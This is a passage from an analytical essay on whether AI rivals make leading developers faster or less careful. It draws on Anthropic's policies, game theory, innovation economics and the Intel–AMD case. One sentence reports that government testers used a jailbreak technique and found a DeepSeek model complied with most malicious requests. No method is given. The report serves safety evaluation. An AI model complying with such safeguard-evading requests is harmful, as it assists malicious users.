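Riggs gave the most detailed assessment from the time, on 28 March. He thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner, or to affect the ones after that. He reasoned that if OpenAI did want to launch three months early, it would probably cut testing or product development, because it could not shorten training much and still beat Claude 3. He also guessed that any new ideas OpenAI got from Claude 3 could bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. Some readers disagreed, because they expected that Altman would not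 put up for long with the public believing Claude was better.

Twelve days later, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo took the top place back from Opus. OpenAI may have released it in response, or may have planned that date all along. GPT-5, the model most people were waiting for, did not appear until August 2025. That fits Riggs's forecast but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows when GPT-5 would have appeared without Claude 3. Riggs expected little reaction because Claude 3 was only slightly ahead, but he thought a rival model as good as the one OpenAI planned for January 2025 might have led OpenAI to put far more of its future resources into capabilities.

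### Could two leaders keep others out?

Gwern thought Anthropic's pitch deck did not necessarily contradict a promise to release only second-best models. A company could be far ahead of newcomers without being ahead of OpenAI, and it could keep its best model private. The market might then settle into a stable duopoly, with Anthropic second to OpenAI.

Two leading developers could deter a newcomer with the threat that they will release improvements they have held back or cut their prices. If the newcomer spent $10 billion on a model that could compete for first place and the leaders did either, it would end up third, with a product that nobody had much reason to buy. To recover the $10 billion, it would need $20 billion in sales if it kept half its revenue after running costs, but $100 billion if a price war left it with a tenth. A newcomer that foresaw this would stay out. Gwern compared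 this arrangement to Intel and AMD in computer processors. If it worked in AI, a strong company in second place would slow the field by discouraging entrants, whereas some people expect its success to attract them.

Critics asked why such a market would support two companies and not one. One possible answer is that large customers would buy enough from the second company to sustain it, so that they wouldn't depend on the first. Critics also objected that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would rather sell to dozens of developers than to two, and encourages governments to want their own models. Several people doubted that Anthropic could have raised billions of dollars while promising never to offer a better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that investors had accepted stranger terms from OpenAI, which had told them to think of their money as something like a donation. The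 word "anyone" in the pitch deck would most naturally include OpenAI.

The record since then is mixed. Only three companies had held the top place on Epoch AI's index by July 2026, so newcomers have found it hard to take the lead. But they have kept entering the field, and by that date Moonshot ranked above Google. Gwern's threat deters companies that need to make a profit from their models, but it does much less to deter a developer that gives its models away or has a government or a rich parent company behind it.

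Anthropic took the lead with Claude 3 Opus and had regained it twice by mid-2026. Asked after the Claude 3 launch whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, the company said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* had thought a promise to stay behind implausible from the start, because almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep it once it was able to lead. Such a promise is easy to keep while a company is behind, so Anthropic's early years are weak evidence that a strategy of staying second can work. When Claude 2 trailed GPT-4 in 2023, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was holding back or had simply not caught up.

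## Two arguments about whether rivalry makes developers more careful

A close rival can also affect how carefully the leader works. Some people think the effect can be good, because a careful company near the frontier gives its competitors a reason to raise their own standards. Others think safety depends on a long lead, which gives a company time to be careful, and that every close rival reduces that time. Anthropic has made both arguments, the first mostly about American companies and the second mostly about China.

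### The race to the top

Anthropic wrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly in the hope that other companies would introduce similar policies. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) defined a *race to the top* as one in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. In a *race to the bottom*, rivals cut safety work because the others do, or might.

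One argument starts from the premise that a single company can't stop AI by staying out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares AI progress to a bus: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If he is right, a careful company that stays out loses its influence and does little to delay AI.

The company also has to be close to the frontier. Besides the research reasons it gave in 2023, Anthropic thought that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence that such models were very dangerous. Setting an example requires a strong model too. A filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons proves little if the model was too weak to help, or if nobody was paying to use it. A company with a poor product gives up almost nothing by adopting strict rules, so its competitors learn little from its example. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) sets out this argument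 before criticising it, and adds that being at the frontier helps a company hire the best safety researchers and gives it credibility with policymakers.

Competitors also need a reason to copy a more careful developer, and customers might provide one. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that if safety research also made models more useful, other developers would want to invest in it. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both better behaved and easier to sell. Researchers might provide another, if a company has to improve its safety standards to stop them from leaving for a more careful employer.

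Amodei puts more weight on the law. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that when one company is much more responsible than the rest, regulators have more reason to go after the others. The threat of regulation can therefore improve their behaviour before any law exists. Lawmakers can also turn the responsible company's practices into law. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei wants them to start by requiring every frontier company to be open about its safety practices. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic makes copying easier by sharing much of its safety research, including its work on what happens inside a model and on training models to follow written principles.

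In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 document, Matuschak objected that the document never explained why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He also thought it ignored the strong incentives to speed up that the company's founders, funders and staff would have. Amodei's point about regulators partly answers the first objection, but not the second.

Dubach worries instead that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. That seems right only if safety doesn't win the contracts. A company that loses a hospital chain's business because its model leaks patient records has good reason to copy the company that won it. But customers who buy a model to write code may not care whether it could help someone make a weapon, so they put little pressure on the developer to prevent that.

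In a talk transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that other companies sometimes do something great and Anthropic follows them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A race to the top on these terms would spread affordable improvements, but it wouldn't necessarily give anyone more time.

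### Safety from a long lead

The opposite argument is that rivalry makes developers less careful, because care takes time and money that could go into finishing a system sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe responsible development as testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. They expected that a company certain of finishing first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile, and that a company in a race would invest less because time would be worth more to it.

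Suppose one company skips some tests to move faster. Its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, so they have a reason to skip tests too. If they all do, each is about as likely to win as before, but the winner's system is more dangerous. They would all have preferred that everyone keep the tests. Askell and colleagues think drug companies mostly avoid this because regulation and liability make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

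Saving a month changes who is first only if the companies are within about a month of each other, so a leader with a larger gap behind it has less reason to give up safety for speed. When two front-runners are close, each has more to gain by cutting corners while the other is careful, and each knows the other has the same incentive.

The paper describes this as a game between two companies. Let a be the value to a company if both are careful, b if it is careful and the other cuts corners, c if it cuts corners and the other is careful, and d if both cut corners. If p is the probability that the other company will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

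p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

With invented values of 10 for a, 0 for b, 6 for c and 4 for d, a company should be careful if it is more than 50% sure that the other will be. Suppose the gap then narrows, which makes a shortcut more likely to decide who wins and raises c to 9. The company now has to be more than 80% sure. If c rises to 11, cutting corners is the better choice even if the other company is certain to be careful.

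Other things besides a longer lead can change these numbers. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 3 on any company that cuts corners, c falls from 9 to 6 and d from 4 to 1, and the company only has to be 20% sure. Publishing test results can raise p, because each company can see what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues recommend more outside oversight and joint research on shared problems, and they stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Their paper therefore supports both the long-lead argument and some of the methods that Anthropic hopes will produce a race to the top.

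They also limit their claim to cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they call their analysis one of "more pessimistic scenarios". If a company can do just as well by waiting and copying, it has less reason to rush. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more chances to build trust than a single game does.

A long lead doesn't guarantee care either. The leader may not believe in the danger, or may not realise how far ahead it is. Askell and colleagues note that a company that could shut out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to be safe, presumably because its customers would have nowhere else to go. The argument works best for a leader that wants to be careful and has time to spare, but can still eventually lose its customers.

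### The United States and China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the long-lead argument to countries. In the better of the two possible futures it describes, a small number of American developers share the frontier, and the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the worse one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

According to the paper, a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese developers could make work on safety and governance, by companies or by governments, "more difficult, and less likely". If Chinese developers are level with American ones, or even just close behind, companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release models quickly, without prudent safety measures first. Governments may also hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that talks with China about safety have the best prospects when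 the United States has a large lead.

The evidence in that part of the paper is about how Chinese developers behave. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are reasons to worry about careless developers having powerful models, but they don't show that American companies test less when Chinese ones catch up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the paper's proposals, which would hold back some of its competitors.

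In a more concrete version of the argument, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. But by Epoch AI's measure, the average gap since 2023 has been seven months, so using six would leave one. To widen the gap, Amodei said, American companies could develop faster, which would leave them less time to be careful, or the government could slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips. He preferred to rely on the restrictions as far as possible, but admitted there were "real trade-offs" and that the approach might not work.

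### Holding both views

A race to the top requires a careful company close enough to the leader to influence it, but according to the long-lead argument, a rival that close makes the leader less careful. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of everyone and plans to spend two of those months on extra tests. Anthropic then closes the gap to three weeks. OpenAI now has a good example to follow but may no longer feel able to spend the two months. Whether the public is safer depends on what OpenAI copies from Anthropic and whether it would really have run the tests.

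Copying better practices can't always make up for lost time. A company can adopt a better filter fairly quickly, but some questions take months to answer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help people do dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

How careful the rival is matters more to the argument about setting an example than to the argument about time. A careless company in second place leaves the leader with as little time as a careful one would, but sets no useful example. Someone could therefore welcome Anthropic as a close second to OpenAI but object to a less careful company in the same position.

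Amodei reconciles the arguments by treating domestic and foreign rivals differently. He told ChinaTalk that the same law can cover all American companies, whereas the United States and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no higher authority to enforce an agreement. On this view, close rivals at home are acceptable and may even be useful, but foreign rivals should be far behind.

This combined view depends on the law, or at least a believable threat of it. Without either, an American rival three weeks behind leaves the leader no more time than a Chinese one would. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that the subject had made little headway at the federal level. It also pointed to new rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing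 a plan makes a company easier to check, but doesn't by itself give the company more time.

The combined view also requires someone to use the lead over China to slow down. A two-year lead adds little safety if American companies use it to race each other. If only one of them slows down for six months, it stays ahead of China but falls behind its American competitors. They would have to slow down together, which a large lead over China allows but does not guarantee.

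Anthropic's commitments to delay depend partly on what its competitors do. Version 3.4 of its policy has special commitments for "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make the same case.

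Under the policy, one careless company close behind, whether American or foreign, is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. It says it doesn't promise more on its own because the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. It argues that if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

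The same reasoning also raises a problem for Anthropic's decision to compete with OpenAI. If Anthropic would use a clear lead to be careful, OpenAI might have done so too, had Anthropic not competed with it. To defend both the value of its own lead and its decision to compete, Anthropic has to believe that OpenAI would have spent little of a longer lead on safety, or that Anthropic's example has done more for safety than the lost time would have. Some defenders make the second case by arguing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, alone at the frontier, probably wouldn't have done as much safety testing or worked as closely with government testers.

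### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for a race to the top would be a competitor copying a burdensome safety practice and keeping it when the burden grows. Publishing a policy requires little of a company, while a filter against biological weapons uses computing power and sometimes blocks a biologist with a legitimate question. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months, which Anthropic credits to its example. Anthropic also notes that some companies have introduced filters like its own.

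Dubach points out that all three companies may have responded to the same pressure from regulators. This is hard to rule out, especially since Amodei gives the threat of regulation as one reason companies copy each other. A costly practice that competitors adopted soon after Anthropic did, when no regulator was asking for it, would be evidence against this explanation.

Dubach suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread, and thinks capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. That comparison can show whether safety is keeping up, but not whether Anthropic helped, because safety practices might have spread even more slowly without it.

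The most direct evidence for the long-lead argument would be a company cutting its tests short as a rival approached. Better tools can also shorten testing, so the evidence would be more convincing if the same company dropped tests it had planned, or went back to longer ones after the rival fell behind. A company that rushed its models out despite a comfortable lead would count against the argument.

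Both kinds of evidence could appear at the same company. OpenAI might adopt one of Anthropic's filters and, in the same month, cut its testing from eight weeks to three. People who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether the rivalry had made OpenAI safer, because they might disagree about how much the filter and the lost testing time each matter.

Broken or weakened commitments are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The change fits the long-lead argument, since Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason. It may also start to reverse the race to the top. A critic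 asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research group GovAI, expresses hope that other companies will copy the new safety reports that came with the change, but warns that they may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have influenced its competitors to be less careful.

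## When a close rival makes a leader innovate more: the economic theory

Economists have long studied whether a rival makes a leading company innovate faster, but most of their models leave out safety, so they bear only on speed. A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn with the innovation and what it would earn without it. A close rival usually lowers both amounts. If it lowers the second by more than the first, the leader has more reason to innovate quickly.

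### Companies with something to lose

Suppose a company sells the only product of its kind and earns $6 billion a year. A better version would earn $10 billion, but customers would stop buying the old one, so the company would gain only $4 billion. A newcomer with no old product would gain the full $10 billion from the same invention. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1962, and economists call it the *replacement effect*. It applies to AI too, because many buyers of a leader's new model were already paying for the previous one. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) explains that in many models of economic growth, the effect is so strong that established companies do no research and every invention comes from an outsider.

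Arrow's comparison assumes that the company keeps its 6 if it does nothing. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens if a newcomer makes the invention instead and the two companies have to compete. Suppose the established company then earns 3 and the newcomer 5. Getting the invention first is worth 7 to the established company (10 minus 3) but 5 to the newcomer, so the established company will outspend the newcomer to get it. The result holds because two competitors earn less between them (8) than one company that owns both products (10).

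This threat makes the established company move first, but not necessarily quickly. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out that in Gilbert and Newbery's model, a tiny advantage is enough for the established company to keep rivals out while otherwise acting as a monopolist (*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, 1983).

Jennifer Reinganum answered in 1983 that research is uncertain. An established company can't be sure that a newcomer will succeed this year, and it keeps earning its 6 until somebody does. The newcomer earns nothing until the invention arrives, so it has more reason to hurry. If the invention would capture the whole market, winning is worth 10 to either company and losing is worth nothing. In that case, the replacement effect leads the newcomer to spend more on research. On this view, a challenger may speed up the frontier through its own work, even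 if the leader doesn't react.

### The step-by-step model

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model of many industries, each with two established firms that both do research. Technology advances in steps, and each step makes the product cheaper to produce. The two firms in an industry are either level or one step apart, and a trailing firm has to draw level before it can take the lead.

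A firm that is ahead can undercut its rival and take the whole market, so the trailing firm earns nothing. When the firms are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete. They might keep prices high and share the profit, or cut prices until neither earns anything. The table gives invented profits for two cases that differ only in how hard the firms compete.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
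|---|---|---|
| Profit when ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Profit when level | 5 | 2 |
| Profit when behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 5 | 8 |
| Gain from catching up | 5 | 2 |

Fierce competition gives firms that are level with each other more reason to innovate, because staying level earns them little. This is the escape-competition effect. Fierce competition also gives a trailing firm less reason to catch up, because catching up would at first only bring it level, where profits are low. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Even under the fiercest competition, the trailing firm does some research, because it has to draw level before it can lead.

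The leader, however, does no research. If it took another step, the trailing firm would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and be one step behind again, so the leader would have paid for research and gained nothing. The frontier therefore advances when one of two level firms pulls ahead, then stands still until the other catches up.

The average time between one advance and the next is therefore the sum of two waits:

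T = 1/(2R) + 1/(C + h)

Here R is the rate at which each level firm innovates, and the 2 is there because both are trying. C is the rate at which the trailing firm catches up through its own research, and h is the rate at which it catches up by copying, which costs it nothing. In the model, a firm that doubles its rate of innovation pays four times as much for research. If P is the profit from being ahead, g is the gain from pulling ahead, and firms value future profits as much as present ones, the rates are

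R = √(h² + 2g) − h

C = √(h² + R² + 2P) − h − R

A larger g raises R and lowers C, so fiercer competition shortens the first wait and lengthens the second. The waits below assume P = 10, h = 1, and an arbitrary time unit of 1,000 days.

| Profit when level | Days until a firm pulls ahead | Days until the other catches up | Days per step of the frontier | Share of time level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
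| 5 | 216 | 355 | 571 | 38% |
| 4 | 192 | 375 | 567 | 34% |
| 2 | 160 | 413 | 573 | 28% |

The frontier moves fastest in the middle row, where competition is moderate. When competition is mild, the firms are slow to leave the level position and spend more of their time there, so a stronger reason to pull ahead speeds up innovation a lot. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, and the two then spend most of their time one step apart because the trailing firm has less incentive to catch up. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern that economists call an *inverted U* and that Aghion and colleagues also report in British patent data.

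The differences in this example are tiny, about 1% between the highest and lowest values. The ease of copying has a larger effect. Going from mild to fierce competition lengthens each step from 590 days to 625 if h is zero, but shortens it from 606 days to 517 if h is 3. When copying is easy, the trailing firm soon catches up, however discouraged it is, and the escape-competition effect then dominates. Aghion and colleagues show more generally that easier copying makes the inverted U peak higher and at fiercer competition.

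In this model, the leader doesn't innovate while it is ahead, so if a developer kept a promise to stay second, always one step behind, the frontier would stop advancing. A trailing firm there speeds up the frontier only by catching up. But this result depends on the assumption that leads can't grow, which fits AI badly. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own record-setting model with a better one before anyone else passed it.

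### When leads can grow

In their earlier paper, Aghion and colleagues let a lead grow to any size, so a leader can gain by taking another step. The gain usually shrinks as the lead grows. With invented numbers, a firm might earn 3 when level with its rival, 8 when one step ahead and 9 when two steps ahead. The first step is worth 5 and the second only 1, because the firm already has most of the customers. Leaders therefore keep doing research, but in the paper's simulations they do less of it than firms that are level with their rivals.

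When two firms are level, both are also working to advance the frontier, whereas a trailing firm's research only helps it catch up with the leader. If every firm takes one step a year regardless of position, the frontier advances an average of two steps a year if the industry is always level, one if it is never level, and 1.5 if it is level half the time. Level firms typically also work harder, which widens the difference.

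A rival can speed up progress at the frontier by putting pressure on the leader and by attempting the next step itself. A developer that matches the leader but refuses to pass it still applies that pressure and gives up only its own attempts at the next step.

In this version of the model, stronger competition nearly always speeds up growth. Simulations used numbers that roughly matched American growth and research spending after the Second World War, and varied the size of each technological step. Competition slowed overall growth only when the steps were far larger than those data would allow. With very large steps, a firm that is one step ahead already earns almost as much as it ever could, so it has little reason to innovate further. This is close to the 2005 model, in which the leader does not innovate. AI would resemble this case if each new generation of AI models captured nearly the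 whole market.

A little copying usually speeds up growth because firms draw level more often, although it can slow growth when competition is already near its most intense. A lot of copying always slows growth, and as copying becomes instant, growth falls to zero because nobody can profit from a lead.

These results depend partly on how a trailing firm catches up. In the main model, it can draw level with a single innovation, however far behind it is. When Aghion and colleagues made long gaps harder to close, leaders and firms level with their rivals did more research, and trailing firms did less. Rivals were level less of the time, and competition slowed growth in more cases.

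The paper also considers a leader that finishes an innovation and holds it back so that its rival can't study it. This was profitable in some simulations, but never for a firm whose latest innovation put it only one step ahead. An AI company with a long lead might likewise keep its best model private until a rival came close, in which case the rival would affect when the model was released.

### Races with a finishing line

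In the step-by-step models, firms always have another step to take. Economists have also studied *patent races*, where a small lead can end the contest. The first firm to finish an invention wins a prize, and the other usually gets nothing.

Fudenberg and colleagues begin with two firms whose chance of success grows with experience. Either could make money if it raced alone, but both would lose money if they raced each other from start to finish. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, so a rival that stayed in would lose money. Both can foresee this, so the trailing firm drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and has almost as good a chance of making the discovery. The leader then carries on as it would have without a rival.

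Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, which models a race without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as it would have alone, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. These results support the view that a trailing developer adds little speed. In Reinganum's races, by contrast, past research doesn't affect the chance of success today, so nobody can get ahead and nobody has a reason to give up.

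A trailing firm stays in the race if it has hope of *leapfrogging*, or passing the leader before the finish. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If the race has several stages, a firm with less experience may get lucky and complete a stage first. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a trailing firm can catch up before the leader is able to respond.

Their model of the delay shows how much a small gap can matter. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. If both firms are two steps from the finish, both take two steps in that period. If the trailing firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader takes one step per period, which costs less per step.

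Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish and its rival is three steps away. If the leader always took the slow pace, its rival would take two steps, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader always took the fast pace, its rival would give up, and the leader could save money by slowing down. So both have to be unpredictable. Drawing level costs the rival 20 and is worth 30 (half of the prize, less the 20 it must spend on the final period). The rival is therefore indifferent between trying and quitting when the leader goes slowly two thirds of the time. The leader goes fast the other third of the time, even though, by the same kind of calculation, its rival tries to catch up only about one time in fifteen.

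The rival in this example does almost no research and expects to gain nothing, yet it makes the leader go fast a third of the time. Judging the pressure by the rival's own progress would therefore underestimate it. The pressure also grows with the prize, and the leader goes fast three quarters of the time if the prize is worth 200. But a larger prize makes no difference once the rival is two steps behind. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the smaller the gap at which the follower quits.

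Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms choose any level of effort in a two-stage race. The leader always spends more on research than the trailing firm. Both spend more if the trailing firm catches up, because the leader then has more to lose, its rival has more to win, and each responds to the other's extra effort. Leaders keep doing research in this model, unlike in the 2005 model, partly because they earn nothing until they finish the race and so have no existing profits to replace.

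When two firms are tied and one first takes the lead, the effect on their effort is less certain. Being closer to the prize encourages the leader to work harder, but its rival may slow down or quit, which lets the leader relax. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations in which the rival stayed in the race, the new leader sped up. The firm that fell behind never sped up, and it was most likely to quit when the prize was small or the fixed cost of staying in the race was high.

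Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader makes more effort than the trailing firm, and that effort rises as the gap closes. Laboratory experiments only partly support these results. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort and trailing players the least. But in another experiment, which tested the 1987 model and is also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than close followers.

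### What decides the answer for AI

In theory, whether a trailing developer speeds up the leader depends partly on how easily companies can copy each other. A model by Billette de Villemeur and co-authors links the cost of copying to whether companies race to be first or wait for someone else to go ahead. In early 2026, the best open-weight AI models were about four months behind the frontier. Copying at that speed keeps rivals close but still gives the leader a few months to profit from each advance, so it favours the escape-competition effect. If copying took four days, few companies would want to pay for the next advance.

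The length of the lead matters too, but in these economic models it is counted in steps, not weeks. If a step is a new generation of AI models that takes six months to build, two companies three weeks apart are practically level, even though a public ranking puts one of them second. OpenAI was in that position behind Anthropic in July 2026, while Moonshot, more than four months behind, was closer to a full step away. By this theory, OpenAI should have put far more pressure on Anthropic than Moonshot did.

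AI companies also have to guess how far their rivals have got. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, this uncertainty keeps a trailing firm in the race and makes the leader hurry to guard against a surprise. *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that stronger patents need not lead firms to disclose more of their innovations.

The effect of adding more rivals is harder to determine, because nearly all these models have only two firms. In the example with fierce competition, a level firm earns 2 and gains 8 by pulling ahead. If a third level firm reduced that profit from 2 to 1, the gain would rise only to 9, so the extra rival would add little pressure. Each firm can also do less research when there are more firms. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by Pietro Peretto in which tougher competition speeds up growth by leaving fewer firms, each of which does more research.

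Their main model also assumes that firms can hire as many workers as they like at the same wage. If the supply of workers is fixed, competition pushes up wages, which reduces the profit from innovating and weakens the effect on growth. AI companies competing for the same researchers and chips face this problem.

Finally, which model fits depends on whether AI development has a finishing line. If companies expect to go on selling better models for decades, the step-by-step models fit best. If they expect one of them to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, as Anthropic told investors in 2023, AI is more like a patent race. Distant rivals should then give up, and a close one should matter more as the finish approaches. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, two firms that are level work harder in the second stage than in the first.

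A rival's promise to stay second would do more to slow the leader in a race for a single prize than in a continuing market. In a single-prize race, a rival that will certainly never finish first is no threat, so a leader that believed the promise could slow down. In a continuing market, the rival still takes customers each time it catches up, even if it never moves ahead.

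## Evidence on speed from other markets and technology races

The closest test of whether a rival in second place speeds up a leader comes from computer processors. Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and AMD was behind for most of that time. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Studies of other markets give different answers, partly because some look at leaders, some at the companies chasing them, and some at whole industries.

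### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon had 12 years of quarterly data on research spending and on the speed, price, cost and sales of Intel's and AMD's processors. AMD was in the market the whole time, so they could not compare years with and without it. Instead, they built a model of the market and simulated what would have happened without AMD.

In the model, each company decides every three months what to charge and how much to spend on research. Research either makes its best chip 20% faster or achieves nothing, and spending more improves the odds of success. A company that is behind gets better odds for the same money, because it can learn from the leader. Buyers compare the new chips with the one they own and decide whether to upgrade or wait.

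Goettler and Gordon estimated seven numbers, such as how much buyers would pay for speed and how efficiently each company turned research money into progress. They chose the values that made the simulated market most like the real one in 15 respects, including average prices and rates of improvement. They then simulated each version of the market 10,000 times.

| Version of the market | Quarters in which the best chip improves | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
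|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD as they were | 59.9% | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel and an equally strong rival | 50.1% | $147 | $652 million |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1,672 million |

The difference between the first and last rows is small. Over ten years, Intel alone would have made about one extra 20% improvement and spent twice as much on research to get it. Buyers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the better chips would not have made up for 50% higher prices.

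Intel would have kept innovating without AMD because processors last. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older computer. If Intel had stopped improving its chips, people would have kept their old computers, so Intel was competing with its own past sales. Without AMD, it could also have charged more for each upgrade, which would have made research more profitable.

An equally strong rival slows progress the most, because price competition is then so fierce that neither company earns much from a better chip. Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which Intel had half the customers to itself and competed with AMD for the rest. The best chip improved 4.8% faster there than in the real market, a slightly larger gain than in a market without AMD.

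### How the leader reacts as the gap closes

In the same model, a leader's response to an equally strong rival catching up depends on how much the two can learn from each other. With as much copying as Goettler and Gordon estimated for the real industry, the leader does less research as the gap closes. Losing the lead does limited harm because the company can catch up by copying and lead again later.

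If the companies can't copy each other, the leader works harder as its rival approaches, and hardest when the rival is one step behind. Leading is then worth much more, because a company that loses the lead may never regain it. But a rival that falls seven steps behind gives up, and the leader relaxes. Most of the simulated histories end this way, so the average rate of improvement is even lower than with copying. The best result for two equal companies comes between these extremes, at 40% of the estimated amount of copying, where they improve the best chip 11% faster than Intel would alone.

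In the real data, both companies tended to improve their chips more after quarters in which the gap between them was wide, but the pattern was weak enough that it could easily be chance.

The 4.2% figure depends heavily on the model. A formal statistical test rejects the model as an exact description of the market, which Goettler and Gordon consider normal for a model this simple. The result also reversed when they assumed that companies set prices without thinking about future upgrades, with Intel and AMD together innovating slightly more than Intel alone. The safer conclusion is that AMD made processors much cheaper but had little effect on how fast they improved.

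### Would an AI leader behave like Intel?

Customers usually rent AI models, paying by the month or by usage. A subscriber satisfied with last year's model keeps paying for it, whereas someone satisfied with last year's processor pays Intel nothing more. Without rivals, an AI company would therefore have less need to improve its product than Intel would.

Whether competition speeds up innovation also depends on how quickly new customers arrive, because a monopolist can sell to first-time buyers without improving its product. In Goettler and Gordon's main model, new buyers equal to 2.6% of the market arrive each quarter. If they arrived fast enough, two companies would innovate more than one. Two companies also innovate more when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Both conditions could hold better for AI than they did for processors, since AI has been gaining customers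 quickly and a programmer may be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Other results point the opposite way. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, making chips wear out faster reduced innovation more with two companies than with one. Buyers gain less from choosing the better chip if they will use it only briefly, so the companies have less reason to compete on quality. The simulated chips lost up to 20% of their quality each quarter, which is still not the same as renting. AI companies also learn from each other quickly and often swap positions, much like the simulated companies whose leader slows down as its rival catches up. The study is a reason to doubt that a close rival always speeds up the leader, but its estimate can't be applied directly to AI.

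### What happened when AMD fell behind and came back

Intel and AMD's later history offers a rough check. Intel regained a clear lead in 2006, and a new AMD design in 2011 failed to close the gap. From 2007 to early 2017, Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores (units that work in parallel). In March 2017, AMD launched its Ryzen processors with up to eight. Intel raised its mainstream maximum to six that October and to eight a year later.

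Intel's slow years count somewhat against Goettler and Gordon's result, which implies that Intel would have innovated at least as much without serious competition. Many people think Intel grew complacent until a rival pushed it to move faster. But Intel was also having technical trouble. It had planned to introduce its next manufacturing process in about 2016 and could not produce chips with it in large numbers until 2019.

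Seven months is also too short to design a new processor, so Intel must have been working on its six-core chip before Ryzen came out. Intel may have been responding to what it expected from AMD, or AMD may have affected only the price and launch date. Ryzen did not solve Intel's manufacturing problems, and in 2020 Intel announced that its next manufacturing process would also be late. Much of the progress after 2017 came from AMD and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made AMD's most advanced chips. AMD sped up progress mainly by advancing the frontier itself, which a company that had promised to stay second would not have done.

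### Disk drives and the companies behind the leader

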